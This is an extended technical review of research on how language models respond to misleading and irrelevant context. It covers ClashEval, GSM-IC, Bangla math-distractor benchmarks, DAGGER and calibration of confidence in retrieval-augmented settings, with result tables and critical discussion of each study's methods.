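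One question asks which film has the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. The generated passage mentions a popular but incorrect belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B, a small open model, answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* even though the gold passage was also in its input. Believing the generated passage would have made a reader less confident in that film, so trust in a bad source does not explain the model's error.

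Some questions have several valid answers, but a dataset may list only one. Amiraz and colleagues acknowledge that their method can then label a useful passage as distracting. A model that answers correctly from that passage would be marked wrong.

A reader can usually find out what a study tested by checking four things:

1. **The sample passages.** Show a passage to somebody who does not know the answer, and ask which answer it favors. If the person names a wrong one, the passage is misleading, whatever the paper calls it.
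2. **The filter.** Amiraz and colleagues removed any passage that contained the correct answer, or from which a second model judged that the correct answer followed. This keeps gold passages out but lets misleading ones through. Running the same check with the wrong answers that the models gave would catch many of those.
3. **The origin of the text.** If a model wrote the passages, the instructions it received matter more than the label. Liu and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a definition and examples of each type, and their definition of "counterfactual" requires specific, plausible support for a wrong answer.
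4. **The evidence that remains.** A misleading passage next to the gold passage tests how a model handles a disagreement in its input. The same passage alone tests whether the model holds on to its closed-book answer, provided that it had the right one.

For the last check, the study also has to establish what the model knew. *Task Matters* (2025) counts something as a model's knowledge only if the model gives the same answer under every variation of the prompt and rejects the alternatives. A single closed-book answer is weaker evidence because it could be a lucky guess.

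### ClashEval

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how often models replace a correct closed-book answer with a wrong one from a document. The models it tested are now old, but researchers still use the benchmark, which changes documents by measured amounts.

The questions number more than 1,200 and cover drug dosages, news, sports records, dates, names and places. GPT-4o wrote each one from a page that contains the answer. The models first answered every question without a document, which gave their closed-book answers, and then answered again with a document in which the answer had been altered.

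The alterations ranged from small to absurd. Wu and colleagues multiplied the true dosages, sports records and news figures by each of ten factors between 0.1 and 10. They moved years by up to 100 in either direction, in steps of 20. For names and places, they made slight, significant and comical changes. Bob Green, for example, became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface, and Miami became Fort Lauderdale, Marisole or Miameme.

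The first three columns of figures below cover cases where the closed-book answer was right and the document was wrong. The last column covers the reverse.

| Model | Kept its right answer | Took the wrong answer from the document | Gave some other answer | Followed the document when only the document was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
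| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

GPT-4o therefore dropped 67% of its correct closed-book answers, including cases where it gave a third answer. The paper also reports a "context bias" for each model (30.4% for GPT-4o), which is half the figure in the third column, probably because its denominator includes both groups of cases. Anyone who quotes ClashEval should say which rate they mean.

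Models adopted a wrong value from a document less often when that value was further from the truth. Bayes' rule requires this, because an absurd value has a very low prior probability. But at the same degree of alteration, Claude Opus followed wrong documents 30% less often than GPT-4o did.

The token probability of the model's closed-book answer also predicted whether the model would keep that answer or follow the document. Wu and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens, sorted the answers into ten bins, and fitted a line to the share of cases in each bin where the model followed the document. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the subject and the model. At a slope of −0.45, the model was 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow the document when its closed-book answer was 10 points more probable.

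That is a weak response compared with the two-answer example, where a rational reader who trusts the source at 80% always follows it when their own confidence is below 0.8 and never does when it is above. Even with the steepest slope, moving from no confidence to complete confidence lowers the share that follows the document by only 45 percentage points. But the token probabilities were poor estimates of the models' knowledge, so it makes sense for a model not to rely on them too heavily. Llama-3's averaged 0.73, although only 23% of its closed-book answers were right, and GPT-4o's averaged 0.68, although only 47% of its answers were right.

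Wu and colleagues also used the probabilities to choose between the two answers. They kept the closed-book answer when its average token probability was higher than that of the answer given with the document, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. Comparing percentile ranks instead of raw probabilities raised it to 75.4%, but errors from ignoring a correct document rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

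Adding more documents had mixed effects. With four similar documents added, GPT-4o took the wrong answer in 38% of cases, down from 58% in the matching run with one document. But Claude Opus's accuracy with a correct document fell from 93.9% to 84.3%.

Wu and colleagues note that these rates do not describe ordinary search, because they deliberately filled the test with false documents. The tables also show only which answer a model chose, not how confident it was in the wrong answers it took from the documents.

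### Later studies that measure confidence

Liu and colleagues found that verbal confidence hardly fell when passages disagreed, and calibration errors were large. Averaged over four datasets, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.093 with the gold passage alone. Adding two misleading passages raised ECE to between 0.445 and 0.525, depending on the gold passage's position, and lowered AUROC from 0.684 to between 0.431 and 0.599. With the gold passage in the worst position, the model tended to be more confident in wrong answers than in right ones.

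In one example, a model had to identify the home planet of a character in *The Simpsons*. The gold passage gave Rigel VII, and two misleading passages gave Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. The model noted the disagreement, chose Omicron Persei 8 because that passage seemed the most direct, and reported 80% confidence. A reader with no prior knowledge and equal trust in the three passages would assign each planet a probability of one third.

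The Bayesian figure is easier to calculate when the researcher states the reliability of the source. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt then gave another model's answer and its accuracy, between 50% and 100%. The researchers had invented this other model, so they could set both freely. They measured the answering model's confidence from token probabilities, after temperature scaling, and compared it with the result of Bayes' rule.

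For example, if a model is 75% confident in one of two latitudes and a source that is 70% accurate picks the other, the model's confidence should fall to 56%, and it should keep its answer. Relative to Bayes' rule, Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview gave much more weight to advice that opposed their answer than to advice that agreed with it. They also became more confident when the second prompt showed their first answer. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see the first answer and in 32.5% when it could not. Showing the answer adds no evidence about the latitude, so it should not have changed the models' confidence.

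When a prompt doesn't state how accurate a source is, the model has to judge that itself. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in almost 670,000 trials. In each trial, a model gave a numerical answer to a question, then received a claim attributed to one of 132 news sites and answered again. The claimed number was the true one multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3.

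The models hardly distinguished reliable sites from unreliable ones. A site's popularity affected how far their answers moved about twice as much as its reliability did, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at moving toward true claims, but no better at weighing sources. The study measured how far answers moved, not how confident the models were, so it shows a fault in the likelihood ratio but not how that fault affects calibration.

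One of the paper's standards, that a model should not change a correct first answer when it meets a conflicting claim, is stricter than Bayes' rule. A reader who is 70% sure of an answer cannot know whether it is correct, and will sometimes have to give up a correct answer when a good source contradicts it.

A model's estimate of its own knowledge can be just as poor. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, models typically rated their confidence 5 out of 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, whether a model had known the fact explained only about 2% of the variation in its ratings. GPT-4o's confidence correlated at 0.31 with the subject's fame and at 0.21 with whether the model had answered correctly beforehand. Claude's ratings correlated about equally with both.

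Pham Van and Tran tried to supply the missing estimates. Their system has a model write down what it knows, trains a small classifier to judge each candidate answer, and adjusts the result for the user's stated share of correct contexts. On GRACE, when given the correct share, the system had an ECE of 0.029 for Qwen3.5-35B and 0.054 for Llama-3.1-8B. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained an altered answer, the classifier's average confidence was 0.49, but only 18% of the answers were right. They trained the classifier on facts from a database, and its calibration did not carry over to ordinary passages.

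### Reasonable errors and unreasonable ones

Following a wrong source can be a reasonable mistake. The reader who switches from 1809 to 1811 because an 80% reliable source says so is wrong this time but has used the available evidence well. The fault would be excessive confidence, such as giving 1811 a probability of 0.9 when the evidence supports only 0.63.

Calibration error also needs careful interpretation here. If a researcher gives this reader only false passages, it will answer 1811 with 0.63 confidence every time and always be wrong, for an ECE of 0.63. The reader was calibrated for sources that are right 80% of the time, but every source in this test is wrong. High ECE on misleading context can therefore come from poor reasoning, from a test with more false passages than the reader had reason to expect, or from both.

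Trust in the source does not excuse errors caused by irrelevant context. The model subtracted her mother's rent from Lucy's balance, but the note about the rent, though accurate, gave no reason to do so even if the model trusted it completely. The same holds for a model that reads about the Eiffel Tower and answers 1889. Irrelevant context has a likelihood ratio of 1 however reliable its source is, so any loss of accuracy or change in confidence it causes is the model's own error.

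## Irrelevant sentences in math word problems

Math word problems are well suited to studying irrelevant context because each has a single numerical answer, and a reader can check by hand that an added sentence doesn't change it. Many later benchmarks build on GSM-IC, which Shi and colleagues published in 2023. The two models they tested date from the GPT-3 era, so the scores are outdated, but the benchmark's design and error-counting methods are still useful.

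### The GSM-IC experiment

Shi and colleagues drew 1,000 problems at random from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with worked solutions. They kept 100 that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Sixty of these take two reasoning steps, and the rest take three to seven. The researchers added one sentence to each problem, just before the question.

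The irrelevant sentences come from templates with blanks for a name and a number. Some templates are in-topic, meaning they stay close to the story, and others are off-topic. In a problem about how many tickets Jeanne needs for the rides at a fair, an in-topic sentence might say how many kilometers somebody rides to the bus station every day, and an off-topic one might give somebody's shoe size. The name either overlaps with the problem's characters (Jeanne's neighbor) or does not (Ada). The number is either within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution, or far outside that range.

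Each problem has eight templates, ten names and eight numbers, which would make 640 versions per problem and 64,000 in all. The finished set has 58,052, probably because some templates lack a blank for the name or the number.

Shi and colleagues checked by hand that every added sentence was acceptable English and did not change the answer. Family members may share money, for example, so a sentence about a parent's money must not change how much the family has. An added sentence can also make a pronoun ambiguous. One problem asks how many cherry saplings "she" has left, meaning Kim. With an added sentence about Kim's mother planting 20 potatoes, "she" could mean either of them, so the final question had to name Kim.

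The added sentences don't seem to have been checked for plausibility. In one problem, Claire is 18 and Jessica is 24, and the added sentence states that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times Jessica's age. He would have been 12 then, and 14 when Claire was born. The sentence is still irrelevant, because the question asks only for Jessica's age.

### Micro, macro and normalized accuracy

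Shi and colleagues count right answers in three ways:

micro accuracy = (versions answered correctly) ÷ (all versions)

macro accuracy = (base problems answered correctly in every version) ÷ (all base problems)

normalized accuracy = (micro or macro accuracy) ÷ (accuracy on the base problems without added sentences)

Suppose a problem has 40 versions and the model gets 39 right. The problem adds 39 right answers to the micro count but nothing to the macro count, because one added sentence led the model to a wrong answer.

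Normalized accuracy adjusts for some methods solving fewer problems to begin with. It can differ from the share of originally correct answers that stay correct when the distractor is added. In the invented test with 100 questions, the model got 80 right without the distractor and 60 with it, for a normalized accuracy of 75%. But 5 of those 60 were questions it had got wrong without the distractor, so only 55 of the original 80, or 69%, stayed correct.

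Macro accuracy depends on how many versions of each problem a researcher tests. To limit the cost, Shi and colleagues ran a random sample of 4,000 versions, an average of 40 per base problem. A model with an independent 95% chance on each version would get all 40 right only 13% of the time, and would almost never get all 640 right. Macro accuracies are therefore not comparable between benchmarks with different numbers of versions.

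### Results for two GPT-3-era models

Most of the results come from code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for writing code. Shi and colleagues tried four prompting methods. Chain-of-thought prompting shows the model one worked example with its intermediate steps. Least-to-most prompting has the model break the problem into smaller questions first. Program prompting has it write a short Python program, which a computer runs. Zero-shot prompting gives no example and adds only the phrase "Let's think step by step". The model always chose the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause the errors.

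| Prompting method | Base problems | Micro | Micro, normalized | Macro | Macro, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0% | 72.4% | 76.2% | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| Least-to-most | 94.0% | 77.5% | 82.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 65.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Zero-shot | 44.0% | 29.0% | 65.9% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

Shi and colleagues summarize this by saying that no more than 18% of the problems a baseline prompt could solve stayed solved whichever sentence was added. Strictly, 18% is the best method's share of all 100 base problems. That method, least-to-most prompting, solved 94 of them without a distractor, and 18 is 19% of 94. With the other three methods, between 1 and 6 of the 100 problems stayed solved whichever sentence was added.

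These failures were spread very unevenly across problems. If least-to-most prompting had an independent 77.5% chance of solving each version, it would solve all 40 versions of a given problem about once in 27,000 tries. It solved all 40 versions of 18 problems, so some problems must be almost unaffected by added sentences, while many of those sentences cause errors on others.

The results for the other model, text-davinci-003, show why both measures are useful. With least-to-most prompting, its micro accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 76.3%, a smaller drop than for code-davinci-002. But its macro accuracy was just 5%, because its errors were spread over nearly all the problems.

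The drop may overstate the effect of irrelevant sentences. Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one prompt had already solved, and chain-of-thought prompting scored 95% on them, against 60.3% on a larger set of GSM8K problems. Even a harmless rewording might have changed some of the correct answers on the chosen problems. GSM-IC has no reworded problems for comparison, but a later benchmark does.

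The model made two kinds of error. In one, it used the distractor's number, as when it subtracted the rent from Lucy's balance. In the other, it gave a wrong answer without using that number. Both appear in a problem about Maria, who buys an $8 bar of soap every two months and so spends $48 a year. The added sentence says that her neighbor buys shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. With least-to-most prompting, the model took 10 months as Maria's own interval and answered $960. With chain-of-thought prompting, it multiplied $8 by 12 and answered $96, and its Python program printed $192. Neither of the last two calculations contains the 10, so searching the working for the distractor's number would catch only the $960 error.

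### Topic, names and the size of the number

Shi and colleagues also split micro accuracy by the three factors. The table gives their figures for code-davinci-002.

| Factor | Chain of thought | Least-to-most | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-topic sentence | 63.1% | 70.8% | 44.1% |
| Off-topic sentence | 80.7% | 83.4% | 63.5% |
| Overlapping name | 68.3% | 77.0% | 50.7% |
| Other name | 76.6% | 78.2% | 58.4% |
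| Number of similar size | 70.2% | 77.2% | 54.3% |
| Number of very different size | 74.6% | 77.8% | 54.5% |

The topic of the irrelevant sentence had the largest effect, with in-topic sentences lowering accuracy by 13 to 19 percentage points more than off-topic ones. An overlapping name lowered accuracy by another 8 points with chain-of-thought and program prompting but only about 1 point with least-to-most. The size of the number changed accuracy by at most 4 points. With chain-of-thought prompting, all three effects were smaller for text-davinci-003, and overlapping names made no real difference to its micro accuracy.

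The result for the size of the number is surprising, because subtracting a rent of $5,000 from Lucy's balance would leave her thousands of dollars in debt, which should prompt a solver to recheck the sum. In ClashEval, models adopted a wrong value from a document less often when it was far from the truth, but the GSM-IC models seem to have made little use of this kind of plausibility check. One possible reason is that a solver who has accepted the sentence as relevant just carries out the arithmetic, whatever the result.

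### Sentences written by a language model

A benchmark built from templates is repetitive, so a model could learn that shoe sizes never matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) used templates differently in GSM-Symbolic, which puts new values into GSM8K problems. Their GSM-NoOp variant adds statements that don't affect the answer. *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mirzadeh and colleagues found significant drops in performance for models of different sizes.

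Yang and colleagues argue that many existing distractors are too easy to spot. In GSM-8K-Adv, for example, a problem about the number of cats in a pet store also mentions the humidity. For their dataset, IGC-MWP, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo each GSM8K problem and its solution and had it write new distractors. Four further prompts checked that each sentence introduced a quantity related to the problem, made the problem harder, fit the story and avoided any hint that it was useless, such as "but he doesn't buy any". When a sentence failed a check, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo the reason and had it try again.

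The generated sentences read like natural parts of a problem. In one problem, Albert buys two large and two small pizzas and eats them all, and the text gives the number of slices in a large, a small and a medium pizza. The sample problem that Yang and colleagues put in the prompt for GPT-3.5-turbo is harder. Five friends split a restaurant bill, and a $5 service fee applies to bills over $26. Their bill comes to $25, so the fee doesn't apply, but a solver has to work out the total before knowing that. Any generated sentence that followed this pattern would take more work to rule out than an irrelevant shoe size, and that extra work could explain part of the drop in accuracy.

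Yang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. It solved 62.0% of the original GSM8K problems, 56.3% of GSM-8K-Adv, 55.8% of GSM-Symbolic and 40.2% of IGC-MWP. GSM-Symbolic also changes the values in a problem, so the model's lower score there is not due to distractors alone.

Part of the 21.8-point drop on IGC-MWP could be marking error, because a language model both wrote and checked the added sentences, with no human verification. In one rejected draft, a girl needs $5 more for a wallet, and the added sentence has her grandparents give her another $2, which changes the answer to $3. If a similar sentence passed the check, a model that gave the correct new answer would be marked wrong.

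### Three Bangla benchmarks

Several recent tests with distractor sentences are in Bangla, a language with roughly 250 million speakers. The largest drops come from DistractMath-BN, which Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, built from 250 problems of one Bangla test (MGSM) and 1,000 of another (MSVAMP). A language model wrote distractor sentences of three types for each problem:

- Related-entity sentences give a quantity of the same kind of object but for another person or place.
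- Orthogonal-attribute sentences give another property of an object in the problem, such as its price when the question asks how many there are.
- Null-effect sentences describe an event that changes nothing, such as a purchase that somebody planned and then cancelled.

GPT-4.1 and one native speaker with mathematical training checked whether the answers were still correct, and 3,685 of the 3,750 problems passed. The problems contain 2.7 distracting quantities on average, compared with one added sentence in GSM-IC. The table shows the results on the larger test, using Shi and colleagues' definition of normalized accuracy.

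| Model | Original problems | With distractors | Drop in points | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 53.7% | 13.0% | 40.7 | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.9% | 35.8% | 18.1 | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.7% | 26.9% | 27.8 | 49% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.7% | 28.8% | 31.9 | 47% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.3% | 48.7% | 23.6 | 67% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 78.2% | 63.1% | 15.1 | 81% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1% | 66.9% | 14.2 | 82% |

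The two Qwen 3 models, which write long chains of reasoning before answering, lost the least. On the 250-problem test the drops ran from 3.2 to 28.5 points. The smallest belonged to a model that solved only 26.4% of the original problems, so it had little to lose. (The results table assigns this figure to Qwen 2.5 7B, the text to Llama 3 8B.)

Al Nazi and colleagues found that error rates were highest with related-entity sentences, ranging from 46% to 94% across groups of models. The ranges for the other two types were 24% to 81% and 27% to 86%. These rates include problems that the models would have missed anyway.

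In *BanglaMATH*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) wrote one to four distractors by hand for each of 60 school problems, with exactly one number in each distractor. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 for the answers without any working. With two distractors, both models lost about 20% in accuracy. With more than two, DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell further than Gemini's. Since 20% of 60 problems is only 12, small differences between the two models mean little.

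In one of their examples, Gemini correctly worked out that two boys, Mintu and Sentu, had 10 and 14 toy cars. The researchers then added that the boys had fewer than 25 cars in total. This is true and not needed, but Gemini changed its answer to 6 and 10, which doesn't satisfy the original conditions. When they also added the price of a car and the hours the boys play each day, Gemini correctly dismissed both as irrelevant but repeated its wrong answer.

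In the same example, DeepSeek V3 wrote that "the previous answer remains valid", which suggests the versions followed one another in a single conversation. If so, a mistake on the version with one distractor could carry over to the later versions, and the count would overstate the damage from the third and fourth distractors. The count could also understate the damage, since a model that had solved the plain version might repeat its right answer.

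Bangla accounts for some of the low scores. When Prama and colleagues translated the 60 problems into English, both models gained about 6.5%. But language alone can't explain why the models score lower on problems with distractors, since the problems with and without them are in the same language.

In *GSM-Plus-BN*, Paul, Karim and colleagues (2026) make the comparison that GSM-IC lacks. They translated GSM-Plus, an English benchmark that alters each GSM8K problem in eight ways, and tested six open models on 1,000 original problems and 8,000 altered ones. One alteration adds a useless sentence on the problem's topic. In a problem where Rubel chews four pieces of gum a day from packs of 15, for example, the added sentence is that a fifth of each pack is strawberry-flavored. Another alteration only rewords the problem, so it shows how much accuracy falls when the wording changes but no information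 is added. The table gives the results with step-by-step prompting.

| Model | Original | Reworded | With distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.3% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 92.7% | 91.8% | 84.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90.6% | 88.8% | 81.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 87.8% | 86.6% | 77.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.9% | 69.1% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.3% | 77.1% | 54.1% |

Rewording changed accuracy by about 2 points at most. The distractor lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points for five of the models and by 22 for Qwen3 32B. Most of the loss therefore comes from the added information, not the rewording.

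Paul and colleagues also tested the models without a step-by-step prompt, but some of those baselines look wrong. Qwen3 32B solved 14% of the original problems but 34% of those with a distractor, and Llama 3.1 8B solved 90% of the originals but 67% when it worked step by step. Accuracy drops calculated from these figures are not reliable.

### DAGGER

Al Nazi and colleagues also propose a remedy called DAGGER. A model that solves a problem in running text or in Python doesn't have to record which numbers it left out. With DAGGER, the model writes a graph instead. Each number and each operation is a node, links show which nodes go into which operation, and each node is marked true or false for "distractor". A separate program then works back from the final answer's node through its inputs and calculates only the nodes it reaches.

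In Lucy's problem, the graph would have nodes for 65, 15, 4 and the rent of 10, with the rent marked as a distractor. The program would work back from the balance and compute 65 + 15 − 4 = $76 without using the 10. The model can still make the old mistake by linking the rent to the subtraction. The format only forces it to decide whether each number is relevant and record that decision.

Al Nazi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to write such graphs in two stages. They first gave the models 3,000 examples that GPT-4.1 had written, keeping only graphs that produced the right answer. They then used reinforcement learning on another 3,000 problems, giving a graph 0.5 points for a valid format, 0.5 for running without errors and 1 for the right answer. They added no distractors to the training problems, which contained 0.21 distracting quantities on average.

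On the larger Bangla test, this training raised Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on problems with distractors to 66.8%, from 48.7% with ordinary prompting. The distractors lowered its accuracy by 12.0 points, down from 23.6. Qwen 3 8B was about as accurate on the same problems, but across all the Bangla problems it used 3,128 tokens per problem, compared with 359 for the trained model. The smaller Gemma 3 4B also improved, from 28.8% to 42.9%, but the distractors still lowered its accuracy by 27 points.

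Some of the improvement may come from the extra math training rather than the graphs. When Gemma 3 12B wrote graphs using only examples in the prompt, without training, it solved 61.1% of the larger test's problems with distractors, well above ordinary prompting. On the smaller test, writing graphs lowered its accuracy from 54.3% to 47.7%. The distractor marks do seem to help. When Al Nazi and colleagues left them out of the first training stage, accuracy with distractors was 60.4% instead of 65.4%, and accuracy on the original problems hardly changed. Writing graphs added 2.0 points on the larger test and 4.3 on the smaller for GPT-4.1, which they did not train.

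### Why a familiar name adds a step

The most damaging sentences in these studies give a quantity of the kind the question asks about and connect it to someone or something close to the problem's subject. In GSM-IC, the evidence is the effect of topic and, to a lesser extent, names. In DistractMath-BN, it is the related-entity type. The checks that Yang and colleagues applied to their sentences favor the same features.

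The likely explanation is what models learn from ordinary word problems. Shi and colleagues point out that in most benchmarks, problems contain only the information needed to solve them. A model trained on many such problems can do well by using every number and choosing the operation from the nearby words. Lucy's mother's rent is a dollar amount next to Lucy's name, and rent is money paid out, so subtracting it looks like the obvious next step, but a shoe size of 10 doesn't fit any operation in a problem about money.

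None of the studies tested this explanation directly, but another result from Paul and colleagues fits it. One of their alterations removes a number that the solution needs, so the right response is to notice that it is missing. In Rubel's problem, for example, nobody knows how many pieces he chews each day. The best model scored 33%. Paul and colleagues attribute this to a lack of complex logical reasoning. But noticing a missing number takes little logic, and a simpler explanation is that the models treat a school problem as if it contains exactly the numbers it needs. That would lead them both to use a spare number and to invent a missing one.

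The explanation doesn't cover every error. Two wrong answers to Maria's soap problem left out the 10, which shows that an extra sentence can also cause mistakes in the steps around it.

### Newer models and confidence

All the models in these five studies date from 2025 or earlier, so none of the results cover the frontier models of 2026. So far, stronger models have lost less accuracy, as with Gemma 3 12B compared with Gemma 3 4B. This is weak evidence that the effect has disappeared in newer models, since Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the best models on plain BanglaMATH problems and its accuracy still fell by about 20% with two distractors.

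A test of a current model would need macro accuracy as well as micro. Suppose a test has 40 versions of each of 100 problems, and a model gets 99% of the 4,000 versions right. The 40 errors could all be on one problem, for a macro accuracy of 99%, or on 40 different problems, for a macro accuracy of 60%. In the second case, at least one added sentence leads the model to a wrong answer on 40 of the 100 problems, though micro accuracy is still 99%.

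The main results of all five studies are accuracies, with no figures for how confident the models were in the answers that distractors changed. Shi and colleagues drew 20 answers per problem for self-consistency, enough to calculate sampling agreement, but used them only to improve and measure accuracy. The nearest exception is from Kadavath and colleagues, whose fine-tuned model adjusted its estimate of success when a math problem came with distracting hints.

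We can calculate from the accuracies how far confidence would have to fall to stay calibrated. With least-to-most prompting, code-davinci-002 was right 94% of the time on the base problems and 77.5% of the time with an added sentence. If its confidence was calibrated at 0.94 on the base problems, it would have to drop to an average of 0.83 on problems with an off-topic sentence and 0.71 on those with an in-topic one. If it stayed at 0.94, ECE would be at least 0.165 on the altered problems. Lucy would accept every answer, since 0.94 is above her threshold of 0.9, and 22.5% of them would be wrong. At $30 for each late payment, these errors would cost her an average of $6.75 per answer, more than twice the $3 it would cost to look up the balance herself.

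## Off-topic and near-topic passages in retrieved context

In a math problem, the distractor is usually one sentence that a researcher has inserted. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the distractors come from the search step, often as several whole passages, and sometimes none of the passages contains the answer. If one does, the model only needs to find the right sentence in it. Otherwise, the model has to give its closed-book answer or decline to answer, and its confidence should be lower.

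### A gold passage with two useless ones

Liu and colleagues, in a paper first titled *NAACL*, tested a model with only the gold passage, then with the gold passage and two others that were both off-topic, both near-topic or both misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the added passages at about the length of the gold passage. The tested model always chose the most probable token and reasoned step by step before stating its confidence as a percentage.

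The study covers four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but this comparison covers only Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to write out long chains of reasoning. The questions came from four tests, with 800 each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from two documents) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions), and 150 from Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions.

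The near-topic passages were mild, because the instructions to Gemini ruled out any information that could lead to a wrong answer. One question asks whether the box office receipts of the 2017 film *Wonder Woman* would cover the cost of a Boeing 737. For this question, the instructions allowed a passage about how airlines negotiate aircraft prices, but not one that gives an average price for the 737, because that price is one of the two figures a reader needs.

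The table gives averages over the four tests. The rows with added passages also average over three positions of the gold passage (first, second and last).

| Passages in the input | Llama: ECE | Llama: AUROC | DeepSeek: ECE | DeepSeek: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold alone | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
| Gold + two near-topic | 0.142 | 0.580 | 0.131 | 0.598 |
| Gold + two off-topic | 0.163 | 0.549 | 0.121 | 0.606 |
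| Gold + two misleading | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.494 |

Misleading passages did by far the most damage to calibration. Since average confidence barely moved, the jump in ECE comes mostly from lost accuracy.

Irrelevant passages raised ECE by only 0.01 to 0.07, but they made confidence much less useful for ranking answers. With two off-topic passages, Llama's confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

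Liu and colleagues also found that, on Natural Questions and Bamboogle, both models were more confident on average with the gold passage and two irrelevant ones than with the gold passage alone. Off-topic text should not change confidence. They attribute the increase to the amount of text, which they say gives the models false certainty. The effect is limited, however, because average confidence cannot exceed accuracy by more than the ECE. Llama was therefore overconfident by at most 16 percentage points on average with off-topic passages, compared with at most 49 points with misleading ones.

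### Off-topic against near-topic

Liu and colleagues conclude that off-topic passages hurt the ranking more than near-topic ones. They report that on Natural Questions and Bamboogle, off-topic passages lowered AUROC by 8.6% for Llama and 15.7% for DeepSeek, while near-topic passages lowered it by 4.6% and 10.7%.

The fuller results, which cover all four tests and every position of the gold passage, agree for Llama but not for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's AUROC fell by 0.047 with off-topic passages and by 0.055 with near-topic ones. The gap between these drops is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, which is about ±0.035 for a test of 800 questions and ±0.08 for Bamboogle, so the safest reading is that both kinds of passage did similar harm.

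The off-topic passages act as a control for length. If near-topic passages do no more damage than equally long off-topic ones, most of their effect in this experiment comes from the extra text, not its subject. In the GSM-IC math problems, by contrast, in-topic sentences did much more damage than off-topic ones. The results probably differ because an in-topic sentence in a math problem includes a number the model can use, such as the rent in Lucy's problem, while Gemini's instructions excluded anything that looked like an answer from the near-topic passages.

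The prompt printed in the paper for writing off-topic passages actually asks for passages that support the right answer, and the sample passages, about a racing circuit in Australia, all repeat the correct length of the track. If the experiment had used such passages, higher confidence would be reasonable. But the prompt was probably misplaced, because a sample input elsewhere in the paper pairs a question about the Paris Agreement with an off-topic passage about making sourdough bread.

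### When no passage contains the answer

Liu and colleagues also gave Llama three useless passages without the gold passage. The table averages over the same four tests.

| Passages in the input | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gold alone | 0.093 | 0.684 |
| Three near-topic | 0.258 | 0.690 |
| Three off-topic | 0.273 | 0.738 |
| Three misleading | 0.777 | 0.416 |

Without the gold passage, ECE nearly tripled, but the model's confidence separated correct from incorrect answers as well as before or better. One plausible explanation is that the questions now vary more in how well the model can answer them. With the gold passage, the model can answer most of them, and its few errors are misreadings it can't distinguish from correct readings. Without the passage, some answers rest on solid knowledge and others are guesses, and the model's stated confidence, though too high overall, partly reflects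 the difference.

With the misleading passages, Llama's AUROC was below 0.5, meaning it tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. As with ClashEval, a test made up entirely of false passages is harsher than ordinary search.

Ordinary search returns a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages. Liu and colleagues tested BM25, which matches keywords, and Contriever, which matches vectors, and found that verbal confidence was on average better calibrated with search than without it. The table gives the average expected calibration error (ECE) with the same plain prompt.

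| Model | No passages | BM25 | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.538 | 0.455 | 0.472 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.576 | 0.463 | 0.517 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.563 | 0.418 | 0.429 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.682 | 0.520 | 0.548 |

All of these values are poor, but those without passages are the worst. Liu and colleagues suggest that retrieved text may remind a model of what it does and doesn't know. A simpler explanation is that search raises accuracy while confidence was already high, which narrows the gap between them without improving self-knowledge. AUROC improved in seven of the eight comparisons, though mostly by less than 0.06, so both explanations may be partly right.

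StrategyQA is an exception. Adding BM25 passages raised Llama's ECE from 0.200 to 0.238 and Qwen2.5's from 0.200 to 0.222. The questions are yes-or-no, so guessing already gets half of them right and retrieval can improve accuracy less.

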